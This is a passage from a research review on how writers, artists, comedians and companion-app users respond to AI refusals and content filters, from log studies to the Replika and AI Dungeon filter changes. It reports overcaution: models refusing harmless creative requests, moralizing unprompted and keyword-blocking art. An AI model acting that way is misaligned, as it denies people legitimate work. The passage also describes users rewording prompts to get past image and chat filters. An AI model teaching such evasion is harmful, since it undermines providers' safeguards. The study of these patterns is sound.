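The outcome covers only one conversation, so it misses users who tried again in a new one, which is the simplest way to retry. There are signs that many users did. With the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, 93 percent of the conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once in the sample. When Kireyev paired refused requests with near-identical answered ones in the three largest WildChat samples, both requests came from the same address in 77 to 84 percent of the pairs. In one pair, a user asked the same question about designing a war game twice in a month, abandoned the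 conversation in which the model refused, and continued the one in which it answered. The count above includes that refusal among the 86 that ended in silence.

People in a family or office can share an IP address, and the pairs don't show whether the refusal came before the answer. But resubmission is common enough that 11 in 100 is best read as a minimum for these users. WildChat includes timestamps and hashed IP addresses, so a researcher could count how often a near-copy of a refused request appears in a new conversation within an hour. The same data can't show how many users took the request to a rival service.

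Most of the models in the logs date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest conversations, with GPT-4.1 mini, are from the middle of 2025. All the conversations are in English. Both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing what models would do, who probably push harder against refusals than ordinary subscribers do. Kireyev's definition of a refusal includes cases where a model declines because it lacks an ability, and these don't involve a guardrail.

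Kireyev's study has two further gaps for creative work. It doesn't separate fiction from other requests, although several of the published examples are creative, including a speech in the style of a gangster. It also covers only the model's first reply. A novelist is more likely to meet a refusal at the twentieth exchange, after she has explained her plot and written half a chapter. By then she has more reason to argue than someone who has typed a single line, but also more reason to drop the scene and keep the rest.

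Interviews can cover what happens after a conversation ends. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about refusals during mental-health support. Some were users and others were professionals such as therapists. They described an experience that began with users' expectations of the chatbot and continued well after the refusal. Participants who rated examples of refusals judged the long-term effects less harmful than the immediate ones, with an average of 4.07 for long-term effects and 3.49 for immediate effects on a seven-point scale where higher is better. A person in distress wants something very different from a novelist, but in both cases the conversation log doesn't show a refusal's later effects.

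### Dislike without protest

Users dislike refusals far more than their logged behaviour suggests. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people send one prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. Pasch trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data. It sorted 88 percent of test cases correctly.

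Ordinary replies won 36 percent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 percent and ethical refusals 8 percent. When an ethical refusal was compared with an ordinary answer, it won only 4 percent of the time. Both models received the same prompt, so differences in what users asked can't explain this result.

Users were a little more forgiving of refusals when the request looked dangerous. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 796 of the 2,655 prompts that led to ethical refusals, and those refusals won 11 percent of their comparisons, against 7 percent for the rest. Many of the unflagged prompts, which made up 70 percent of the total, were jokes, hypothetical questions or requests about cheating in video games. Refusals of prompts flagged for illicit activity won 15 percent of the time, but refusals of prompts flagged for violence won only 5 percent, no better than refusals of sexual prompts.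 Pasch advises caution about single categories, and the violence figure rests on 234 cases. Still, it fits the complaint of a crime novelist, whose requests look violent but aren't meant to help anyone commit a crime.

Voting in the Arena takes little effort, and the rival answer is already on the screen. Votes are therefore good evidence of what people want, but not of what they will do with a single chatbot and no alternative in view. They may better describe a writer who keeps two chatbots open. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use data from the same site to model how refusals affect the choice between models. They also treat the riskiness of the prompt as something users choose, which allows for people who learn to ask for safer things. A count of what users do after a refusal would miss this adjustment, because it prevents the refusal.

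### Whether better wording helps

Providers want users to accept refusals. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran two early experiments with about 105 participants, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. They compared a brief denial that gave no reason with denials that stated facts, offered an opinion or diverted the user to something else. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, and they generally liked being diverted.

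Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger test with 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings. Each participant received a request and a motive to act out. One harmless motive was that of a humorist collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book, and the harmful version was a person looking for jokes to turn against others. The participant then read one of five kinds of reply:

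- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a related, safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and never admits to holding anything back
- full compliance

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full compliance and rated direct refusals worst. Partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again by less than half as much as direct refusal did, and explanations and redirections fell between the two. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what participants expected, and their motives made almost no difference. But participants were playing roles and had no real work to finish, and the researchers could not check how well they kept to those roles.

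Partial compliance makes it hard to tell whether users accept guardrails. Like a default constraint, it hides the limit, so a novelist who gets two vague paragraphs about a troubled nurse sees no refusal to contest. A provider that switched from refusals to vague answers might record fewer complaints and workarounds without persuading any writers that the limit was right.

Better wording can also improve open refusals somewhat. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won comparisons 9 percentage points more often when they were one standard deviation longer, and 1.6 points more often when their content matched the prompt one standard deviation more closely. Longer refusals tend to include reasons or alternatives, but people in such comparisons favour longer replies of every kind, so some of the gain may not come from the explanation.

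Users' reactions also depend on how often they meet refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 replies from systems that refused never, seldom or often. Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals only when refusals were rare. People even preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate. These refusals cited missing or conflicting information rather than a policy, and users might tire of moral explanations sooner or later than of technical ones. If the pattern carries over, explanations will do least to satisfy a crime or horror writer, who meets refusals every week.

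All of these experiments measured opinions. The only evidence on behaviour comes from Kireyev, who split refusals by the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo at their median length of 349 characters. Short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points (interval 8.0 to 25.2) and long ones by 9.6 (4.5 to 14.6). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Even if it is real, it doesn't show that users accept longer refusals more readily. Most people who continue after a refusal press the same request, so a fuller explanation may give them more to argue with.

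A better-worded refusal makes users less dissatisfied, but no study reviewed here shows that it makes them more willing to work within the limit. To test this, a provider could randomly vary the wording for writers who ask for the same kind of scene, then record over a week whether each writer rewords the request, opens a new conversation, changes the scene or leaves.

Current models often don't refuse in the way users say they like. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 from earlier in 2026. Most of the refusals were explicit, and most models justified them by calling the request harmful or wrong instead of citing a rule or a lack of ability. The models softened their refusals mainly by suggesting something safer, and seldom by showing any understanding of the person asking. Li and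 colleagues suggest that the stated reason may affect whether users revise a request, rephrase it or come to distrust the model, but they did not test this. Their prompts were harmful by design, so a moral tone was often reasonable. When a model mistakenly refuses a novelist in the same tone, it accuses her of sharing her character's intentions.

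## How artists and writers adapt to guardrails

Because chat logs don't show what a novelist does with her chapter after a refusal, some researchers have given artists and writers a generative tool, watched what they did with it and asked them why. They saw many workarounds, and people settling for whatever the tool did well. None of the researchers reports an artist or writer changing what a filter blocks.

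### Thirteen artists and 2,092 prompts

In a five-week study, *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 for text and DALL-E 3 for images. The group included poets, painters, sculptors, textile artists and fan fiction writers. They used the models through a website the researchers built, which logged every prompt and ran the versions Microsoft's cloud service supplied in February 2024. The artists also met in weekly one-hour video workshops. For three of these they made slides, for instance to represent their experiences with the models or to imagine how they would want to "make, not make, or break" generative AI.

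The artists sent 778 messages to GPT-4 and tried 2,092 times to make a picture with DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 blocked 401 of those attempts, or 19 percent. Of the 2,092 attempts, 593 used a prompt that appears only once in the log, and the other 1,499 used one of 325 prompts that artists entered more than once.

Repeating a prompt can get it past a filter. The artists noticed that the same prompt might produce a picture on one attempt and be blocked on the next, and one guessed that the service was checking the finished picture rather than the prompt. She entered a prompt for Oedipus and the Sphinx in the style of the French painter Gustave Moreau three times because the filter rejected the first two attempts. In a letter to Moreau, written for one of the workshops, she apologised for the lack of a proper sphinx and explained that the makers of these tools "don't want to be seen as smut-peddlers".

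But most of the repetition can't have been a response to blocks. If 325 prompts account for 1,499 attempts, the artists re-entered an old prompt 1,174 times. At most 401 of these re-entries came straight after a block, because each blocked attempt can have only one next attempt at the same prompt. In at least 773 cases, the artist's previous attempt at the prompt had produced a picture. People also run a prompt again to see what else the model will produce. Liu, Loverock and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, interviewed eight artists and hobbyists and surveyed 159, and found that experimenting on their own was one of the two usual ways they explored image tools. Many of the 17 who later tried a guidance system still preferred to experiment, because they felt guidance could limit their creativity.

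### The words that went with blocks

Taylor and colleagues also looked for words that set blocked prompts apart from accepted ones. They used logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a block from the words in the prompt:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₀₈₈x₂₀₈₈

Here p is the probability that DALL-E 3 blocks the prompt, each x counts how often one word appears in the prompt, and each b is the weight of that word. A positive weight means the word tends to appear in blocked prompts. The researchers excluded very common words and any that appeared in fewer than three prompts, which left 2,088 words.

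Words about sex and the body were associated with blocked prompts, as were "knives" and "corpses", which a crime novelist might well want on a cover. The word most strongly associated with accepted prompts was "safe". "Female" was linked to blocks and "male" to acceptance, which fits the artists' complaint that pictures of women were harder to get. Slang and hostile words for the police were linked to blocks, while a more respectful word was linked to acceptance. The name of the horror comics artist Junji Ito was also associated with blocked prompts, while that of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli was associated with accepted ones.

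The regression's weights for individual words are unreliable because it has almost as many words as prompts. The researchers also kept repeated prompts in the data, so a picture that one artist requested thirty times counts thirty times. This may be why "banana", "condensed" and "milk" are among the words most associated with blocks. Taylor and colleagues offer the analysis as support for what the artists told them and warn against reading it as a full audit of the filter.

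### What the artists did about it

The artists' behaviour covers four of the five possible responses to a guardrail.

| Response | What the artists did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Used the models for cover letters, client emails, reference pictures and computer code | Nothing |
| Self-adjustment | Stopped asking for erotic writing and made a business presentation instead | The artist's subject |
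| Workaround | Repeated prompts, reworded them or had one model write prompts for the other | The picture, in some cases |
| Alteration | None; the website gave them no control over the filter | – |
| Exit | Two people left after the first week, for reasons the researchers don't give | The artist's use of the tool |

The artists reworded prompts mostly to get past blocks on sexual or political content. They replaced a word with a milder one, named an artist whose style implied the subject, or used objects in place of people. One artist struggled to get any picture critical of the police until she found a term the filter accepted, then added the criticism gradually. OpenAI's usage policy told users not to circumvent its safeguards, so these workarounds broke a published rule even when the picture was harmless.

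The artists had less success with DALL-E 3's default style. One, who had made distorted, asymmetrical pictures with Midjourney, wanted something "haunting", but everything DALL-E 3 produced was "pristine and pretty". The artist asked GPT-4 how to get uglier and stranger compositions, tried its suggestions, and then had it revise a single prompt over seven turns, but none of this worked. Seven of the 13 artists combined the two models this way, which Taylor and colleagues call model chaining. A Native American artist wanted pots with highly asymmetrical designs like those of the Mexican potter Juan Quezada, but DALL-E 3 filled the empty space with repeating patterns even after he told it that nothing should repeat. When another artist asked for a tornado, DALL-E 3 added butterflies.

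These artists often found the polish, a default constraint, harder to get past than a filter, even though it didn't block anything. Users have a reason to try again when a filter sometimes accepts a prompt it has just rejected, but the polish appeared in picture after picture. Taylor and colleagues point out that a style can enter a model at many stages, including the choice of training data and the ratings people give, so users have no single decision to contest. The study itself may also have added to the polish, because the researchers left DALL-E 3's style setting at its default, "vivid", for everyone.

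One artist made the blocks into a work of art. He entered the single word "intimacy" 24 times. The filter rejected five attempts, and none of the resulting pictures showed a same-sex couple. He laid the pictures over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps for the five missing ones. His approach doesn't fit any of the five responses neatly, since he neither got the missing pictures nor changed his request to suit the filter. It is closest to what domestication researchers call conversion, because he used the guardrail to make a point to other people.

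By the fourth week, the same artist had stopped fighting GPT-4 and decided that it was "made for work" and "really good at work". He used both models to produce a long pitch for an imaginary technology company serving queer people, though GPT-4 still kept reframing sex as a safety issue. Other artists also found uses for the models' conventional output. Four wrote or edited cover letters with GPT-4, a crochet artist made free reference photographs, and a textile artist sketched ideas for clients. Woolgar observed something similar at the microcomputer company he studied, where users learned to find problems that suited the machine.

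The study probably overstates how much ordinary artists resist. Taylor and colleagues write that most of the group seemed mainly interested in auditing the models or trying to break them. One artist's favourite moment was feeling that she had broken DALL-E 3. Like the forum users who treated jailbreaking as play, these artists were interested in the limits themselves. One artist also made 713 of the 2,092 attempts, while the median artist made 112.

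### Queer use

Taylor and colleagues explain this using the work of Sara Ahmed, a feminist and queer theorist, rather than domestication theory. Ahmed's term "queer use" describes using things in ways their designers did not intend, or their use by people the designers did not have in mind. One of her examples is birds nesting in a postbox. The researchers combine this idea with Akrich's scripts, and argue that OpenAI's models steer people towards respectable subjects and a conventional style, a kind of steering Ahmed calls "straightening".

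Queer use describes the artists' behaviour well, but like domestication it fits too many outcomes to predict any of them. It covers both an artist who gets a picture past the filter and an artist the designers never considered who uses GPT-4 to tidy up a cover letter. The postbox example is still apt, because the artists gave DALL-E 3 a new use without changing it, as the birds did with the box.

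### Comedians and nudes

Comedians had described similar problems a year earlier. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, in versions now about three years old.

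One comedian who writes dark material said the chatbot "thought I was going to commit suicide" and stopped producing anything. Another asked for a monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, but when a colleague asked for a monologue from a white man's point of view, the chatbot wrote it. A third had to find substitutes for political terms such as "white supremacy". This comedian got round the limit but objected to the extra work, which a count of successful workarounds would not measure. The comedian also thought that people of colour would have to do this work more often because the blocked subjects matter more to them.

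The comedians also complained about timing. They expected to write offensive or clumsy jokes first and discard most of them later, but the chatbot filtered their material before they had explored anything. One wanted performers to set the filters themselves. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend letting users opt in to looser moderation, as some search engines do. In both studies, people were asking for a form of alteration that the tools did not offer.

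Looser filters alone would not have satisfied the comedians. They rated the chatbots at 54.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of support for creative work, on which 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Several found the writing bland whatever they typed, and some believed that a model without experiences could never be very funny. Many used the chatbots for a first draft or the structure of a sketch and wrote the jokes themselves. Mirowski and colleagues had expected complaints about censorship and raised moderation in the group discussions, so it's unclear from the workshops how often comedians would have brought it up unprompted.

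Artists who work with nudes faced a cruder limit. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, sent 161 prompts to each of five image models, and the services censored about 24 percent of the 805 attempts. All five rejected every prompt that contained the word "nude" or a variant of it, including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum and one for a new version of a Modigliani painting. Yet Midjourney and Stability AI's models sometimes produced nude figures when a prompt named a famous painting or statue without using the word. Riccio and colleagues conclude that the services were probably matching keywords.

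A painter can't show a keyword filter that her purpose is artistic, so she has a reason to learn which words to avoid. Image classifiers would not have solved the problem at the time. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three of them on a set of pictures that included more than 140 artworks social media platforms had censored, and reported that the classifiers had clear difficulty telling artistic nudity from pornography.

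Some of the limits Riccio and colleagues found were easy to miss. Microsoft's image service, which ran DALL-E 3, normally returned four pictures, but it returned fewer for a portrait of "a liberal president", without refusing the request. No artists took part in this audit, and the researchers did not repeat their prompts, so it can show where some of the limits were in 2024 but not how anyone dealt with them.

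### Newer tools for stories and pictures

Current models still refuse some harmless creative requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on designing interactive stories, including dialogue, puzzles and maps. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejected four prompts for plots, rules and puzzles because its safety filter classed them as dangerous "cyber content", and it rejected them again when the researchers retried. Some other refusals disappeared on a second attempt or once the prompt stated that the content was fictional. Adding that statement works around the rule while respecting its purpose, as when the crime novelist explains that her poisoning scene is fiction.

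Koenitz and colleagues met a different obstacle when they asked models to fill in the gaps of a partly designed game. When asked about a character's childhood fear of bananas, one model replied that it had no knowledge of such a game and would avoid making things up. This tendency is useful for answering factual questions, but here it restricted fiction by default. The researchers solved the problem by telling the models to act as narrative designers.

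These refusals were a nuisance, but the models were still useful for the work. Fable 5 ranked second overall despite rejecting some prompts. Unlike most designers, the researchers needed every model to attempt the same tasks, so they had a reason to persist. A designer could have taken the hospital map to another image tool.

Switching tools may save an artist more time than any amount of rewording. In tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in image generation, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests, against 0.3 percent for GPT Image 2. For prompts about race, Nano Banana 2 returned nothing 44 percent of the time, even when the wording was neutral, as in a request about the social environment for women in Bangladesh. The prompts concerned subjects that attract stereotypes, so an illustrator would probably be blocked less often. But GPT Image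 2 also refused the hospital map, so a tool that is looser on one subject may be stricter on another.

Softened writing is harder to measure than a missing picture. For *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) held 24 scripted writing sessions with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and judged its replies themselves. They found unrequested moral lessons in six sessions and attempts to tone down the writing in five. Moralizing appeared in only one of the 12 sessions on dark subjects, such as a serial killer, but in five on harmless subjects, such as making breakfast. Excessive agreement was by far the most common fault, appearing in 22 sessions. The evidence is thin because the study tested one model and involved no outside writers, but it suggests that crime novelists may now encounter excessive agreement more often than moralizing.

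### Video and music

Video users have made much the same complaints about filters as the comedians. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, analysed 254 comments under 41 videos on Sora, OpenAI's video service. Commenters said that Sora blocked innocent ideas without explanation, allowed something one day and rejected it the next, and gave them no way to appeal. They also exchanged workarounds, mostly ways of referring to something without using its usual name. Several examples involve characters from a television cartoon, which the filter presumably blocked to protect copyright.

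The same commenters also enforced their own limits, telling people off for using celebrities' faces without consent and for disrespecting the dead. Shen and colleagues conclude that many users objected to the secrecy of the rules and wanted "consistency, explanation, and control, not anarchy". This fits the idea of a moral economy, in which people judge a technology by their own standards, better than it fits a simple wish for fewer rules. But users don't always share what they learn, and some commenters advised each other to keep good prompts secret in case others stole them.

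Shen and colleagues argue that prompts matter more in video than in text, because a writer can revise a chatbot's draft sentence by sentence, while ordinary editing software can't meaningfully change what a generated scene contains. A professional with a visual-effects team could add blood afterwards, but most people on Sora could not. If the argument is right, amateur film-makers have more reason than novelists to work around a block, since a novelist can always write a blocked scene herself. The comments are not enough to test this, because they come only from videos that attracted at least ten comments, and the researchers did not check whether the workarounds succeeded.

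In music, the provider may change a request so that the user doesn't have to. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, collected 101,953 songs that people made with the services Suno and Udio between May and October 2024. Suno blocked the names of real artists, so a user who wanted a song to sound like a particular singer had to describe the style instead. Udio replaced the name with general tags and made the song without requiring the user to change anything. Udio's records keep both the original tags and the replacements, so researchers could compare what people wanted with what the service allowed, which is seldom possible with a chatbot.

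*I made this (sort of)* (2025) is a musician's own account of working with both services. The musician began experimenting with commercial music generators in October 2023 and later looked for ways of "reinserting" a personal voice into their polished output. The musician had never paid much attention to lyrics but came to appreciate them while using Suno, and nearly all the music they have made since then features voice. The tool clearly changed the artist's work, but the change came from something Suno could do, not from a limit on it.

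### Writers who welcomed a refusal

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) asked whether refusals, which are obstacles in most of these accounts, could sometimes help. In mid-2025 they recruited 22 creative writers aged 20 to 33, most of whom had already used AI in their writing. Each brought three ordinary requests from work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and reviewing. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered the requests normally, then refused them all on the researchers' instructions.

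The writers read at least 18 refusals each. Some were plain, some began with a question about why the writer wanted help, and others had a humorous, romantic, inspirational or harsh tone. Every refusal included an argument that it was wrong to ask an AI for help with the task, a statement that an AI lacked the human abilities the task needed, and three suggested alternatives, such as visiting a café or reading a short story.

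Many writers found some of these refusals useful. While they were exploring ideas, a refusal could remind them of sources outside the chatbot, such as real places that would help them describe how a character lived. One writer was refused feedback on a story about a real religion and concluded that the AI might have led them towards something readers would dislike. Another had asked for new ideas and decided to think harder about the ones they already had. Writers who valued doing things for themselves were more receptive to refusals, and one said they would like a refusal for any creative task.

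Others disliked the refusals, either in general or at certain moments. One feared giving up if a refusal came at the very start, when the idea was still unclear. Another said that being refused something they already knew how to do would spoil their enjoyment. Writers generally expected the chatbot to look up facts and correct grammar without argument. They disagreed about tone, and an explanation that one person found caring could sound like a scolding to another. They agreed most on wanting a refusal to come with both a reason and an alternative.

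These results count against the assumption that users always want fewer limits. But they concern limits on how much help a writer gets, whereas a crime novelist's complaint is about limits on what her story may contain. She might be grateful to a chatbot that told her to write the poisoning scene herself because she would do it better, and still be angry with one that told her the scene was harmful. Qin and colleagues also mention that refusals on sensitive themes have frustrated writers.

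The refusals also inconvenienced the participants very little. They had already seen the chatbot's normal answers to the same requests, they knew that the refusals were deliberate, and no deadline depended on the result. Qin and colleagues counted a refusal as accepted if the writer was willing to think about when to use AI instead of ignoring the refusal or getting round it. Accepting a refusal in this sense differs from working within a guardrail, because a writer who takes the advice, closes the chatbot and goes to a café has stopped using the tool, at least for that task.

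Qin and colleagues recommend letting writers customise when and how a chatbot refuses. Under Brehm's theory, a limit that a writer has chosen should provoke little reactance, because it doesn't take away a freedom she wanted to keep. The same kind of setting could therefore satisfy both the comedian who wants fewer limits and asked for control of the filters, and the writer who would like refusals for every creative task.

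### What thirteen artists can show

A small study can establish that something happens. Taylor and colleagues' logs show that rewording got some pictures past a filter, and one writer who welcomes a refusal disproves the claim that all writers resent refusals. Small studies are also good for showing why people act as they do. One artist ran the prompt "intimacy" 24 times to see whether two men would ever appear, a reason nobody could have learned from the logs without the workshops.

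These studies can't show how common any of this is. Seven of Taylor and colleagues' 13 artists used one model to help prompt the other. Even if the 13 had been a random sample of all artists who use such tools, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from 25 to 81 percent. None of the artists altered the filter, but this is even weaker evidence because the website gave them no way to do so. An artist at home might have changed a content setting or switched to a modified open model.

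The participants were not a random sample either, since Taylor and colleagues recruited through social media and their own contacts, and Mirowski and colleagues chose comedians who already used AI. People who reject the technology are mostly missing from such workshops. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports interviews with 15 queer artists in the spring of 2024, including a game designer who never used generative AI and strongly disliked it. As the title suggests, some artists object to what companies do with their work, and looser filters would not resolve that objection. Illustrators who use the tools every week without thinking much about the limits are probably missing too, since a workshop about the politics of AI has little to offer them.

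The studies were also too short, and too far from finished work, to reveal slow changes, such as a novelist who gradually stops describing murders directly over four books. The comedians wrote for 45 minutes and did not have to complete a routine. Qin and colleagues recorded reactions to refusals but did not follow new writing to completion, and Taylor and colleagues did not store the pictures their artists made.

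## When the provider changes the guardrail

Another difficulty with following a novelist through four books is that the guardrail would probably change before she finished the first. The families in the early domestication research could move, ration or sell a television, but the set itself stayed much the same. Peil and Röser's work on re-domestication allows for later upheavals, such as a new baby. Households usually choose these or see them coming, whereas a provider can change a hosted chatbot for all its users overnight without telling them.

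Constant change makes it doubtful that anyone can domesticate a guardrail as a family domesticated its television. It may prevent domestication entirely, or only force users to start again every few months.

### Replika in 2023

The best-documented case is Replika, the companion app whose users told Depounti and Natale about their daily routines. Its owner, Luka, sold a $19.99 monthly subscription that let users make the chatbot a partner or spouse and engage in erotic roleplay, in which the user and the chatbot take turns writing a sexual scene. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that about half of users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

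According to Motherboard, some users complained in 2021 that their Replikas kept starting erotic roleplay they didn't want, even with people who had told the app they were underage. Luka still advertised the feature heavily in the months before February 2023. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025), a study of a Reddit community with 79,000 members, found that the advertising made many users uncomfortable.

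On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children. One of the authority's board members had posed as an 11-year-old and found that the chatbot went along with a sexual conversation until a paywall appeared. The authority gave Luka 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of the company's worldwide turnover.

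Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay in every country. When a user started a sexual scene, the chatbot replied with a stock line about changing the subject. Luka made no official announcement and published no patch notes, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artists memorial became an erotic*. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, later said the company didn't see how to make conversation both unfiltered and safe for everyone.

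Travis Butterworth, one of the affected users, had spent three years with a chatbot named Lily Rose and had "married" it in the app. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reports that the chatbot began rebuffing him one day in early February.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit and compared those from before 3 February with those from the rest of the month. They used software to sort the posts by emotional tone.

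| Posts on Replika forums | 1 January to 2 February 2023 | 3 to 28 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts containing the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts mentioning a mental health concern | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25 to 38 percent, with no such rise in the same weeks of 2022. Many of the apparently joyful posts after the change were ironic jokes, nostalgia for the old chatbot or talk of workarounds.

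The count of refund posts is the closest measure here of how many subscribers left, but it's a poor one. Someone who mentions a refund may have cancelled, may be thinking about it or may be telling somebody else how to get one. Rocha found that declarations of intent to cancel became widespread after the change, but some of those users may not have followed through. Only Luka would know the actual number.

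On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that the company wanted to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were". People who had joined later didn't get this option, though Luka planned a separate app for romance, with advice from psychologists. Tong reports in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* that Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three the next morning. He was delighted, but began to worry that the developers would forget about an obsolete model.

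Two customers paying for the same app could therefore have different guardrails because one had joined a week earlier. Older customers could use the new switch to alter theirs, while newer customers still had the February filter.

### A chatbot that is never quite tamed

*The quasi-domestication of social chatbots*, an article in *New Media & Society*, applies domestication theory to these events. It analyses posts from a popular Replika community on Reddit and concludes that users developed re-domestication strategies to come to terms with the changes. It calls Replika a "quasi-domesticated" object, meaning that users constantly have to find new ways to fit it back into their lives.

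Rocha's examples suggest what such strategies can look like. Many users decided that their own Replika had not changed and that a company filter was rewriting its words. They called the stock replies "nanny messages" and advised one another not to scold the chatbot for them. Blaming the filter let them stay attached to the chatbot while being furious with Luka. Users also taught each other to recognise scripted lines and bring the conversation back after them. One described inventing a private vocabulary that would not set off the filter, and believed the chatbot was helping.

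Blaming the filter changes what the guardrail means to the user, while the private vocabulary is a way around it. In both cases the user adapts to a change Luka made, and she may have to adapt again after the next update.

Haddon holds that domestication is continuous for all technologies, whereas the word "quasi" suggests that others become fully domesticated. A family, for example, may rethink where the computer belongs as the children grow up. The family starts that process itself, but Replika's users had to begin again because of a dispute between a regulator and a company.

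The evidence also over-represents users who stayed. Those who cancelled in February and stopped reading the forum did not come to terms with the change, and they were not there to post about it. Posts from a Replika community can show that re-domestication happens and some of the ways people go about it, but not what share of users manage it.

The grief on the Replika forums is a poor guide to how writers would feel about a new filter. Replika is a companion app, and most of its users don't use it to write for other readers. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, users expected to mourn the loss of their Replika more than the loss of a car, a favourite app or a game character, and only a pet scored higher. A novelist whose chatbot stops writing murders still has her manuscript and can take it to another tool, whereas Butterworth could not move Lily Rose to another app.

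Still, erotic roleplay is a kind of fiction that two parties write in turns, and a filter that cuts in halfway through a scene disrupts it much as it would a short story. Some people also use companion apps and fiction tools for the same purpose. One man quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* said he had used Replika to say things he couldn't say elsewhere, then moved to AI Dungeon for much the same reasons.

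### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Players can invent any world, so it works as a tool for interactive fiction. Latitude, a small company, launched it in late 2019, and it had more than a million players within about two months. By 2021 it depended on OpenAI's GPT-3 model.

Early that year it emerged that some players were using the game to produce stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it agreed with the ban but had to choose between building a filter in a hurry and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. It built its own, which it now describes as rushed and poorly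 executed.

Latitude turned the filter on in late April 2021 without telling players. Some found they couldn't mention an eight-year-old laptop. Vice describes a player whose story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle was flagged just after a swear word. In another of that player's stories, about a mother, the filter stopped the game from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. The filter also missed some stories that it should have caught.

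Few players defended the material Latitude was trying to stop. One player, quoted in the Utah Business article *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*, thought almost everyone could accept the ban itself but expected the company to widen it arbitrarily over time. In DeSanctis and Poole's terms, most of these players accepted the spirit of the rule but objected to its features. Because they couldn't know which words would trigger it, even careful players couldn't avoid trouble by following the rule.

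The first version of the system banned players automatically, including some who had done nothing wrong. Community members also found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt GPT-3, and Latitude later found the same problem in OpenAI's underlying model. The game could therefore write a forbidden scene that the player hadn't asked for, and the system might then ban the player for it. Woolgar saw a milder case in the usability trial, when Ruth blamed herself for the testers' mistake with a printer lead.

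Players complained at least as bitterly about privacy. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might read that player's other stories too. Some players had written about their sexual fantasies, and one used the game to deal with having been abused as a child. That player compared learning about the staff's reading to finding "a hidden camera in the bedroom". In May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a company used by OpenAI's data-labelling vendor, which players had no reason to know existed.

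A crime novelist who would never write what the filter was meant to stop might still mind a stranger reading an unfinished draft. The filter also changed how it felt to write. A security researcher who had examined the game's stored data observed that players now had to consider whether each line was appropriate before typing it. This self-adjustment can affect stories that no filter ever blocks.

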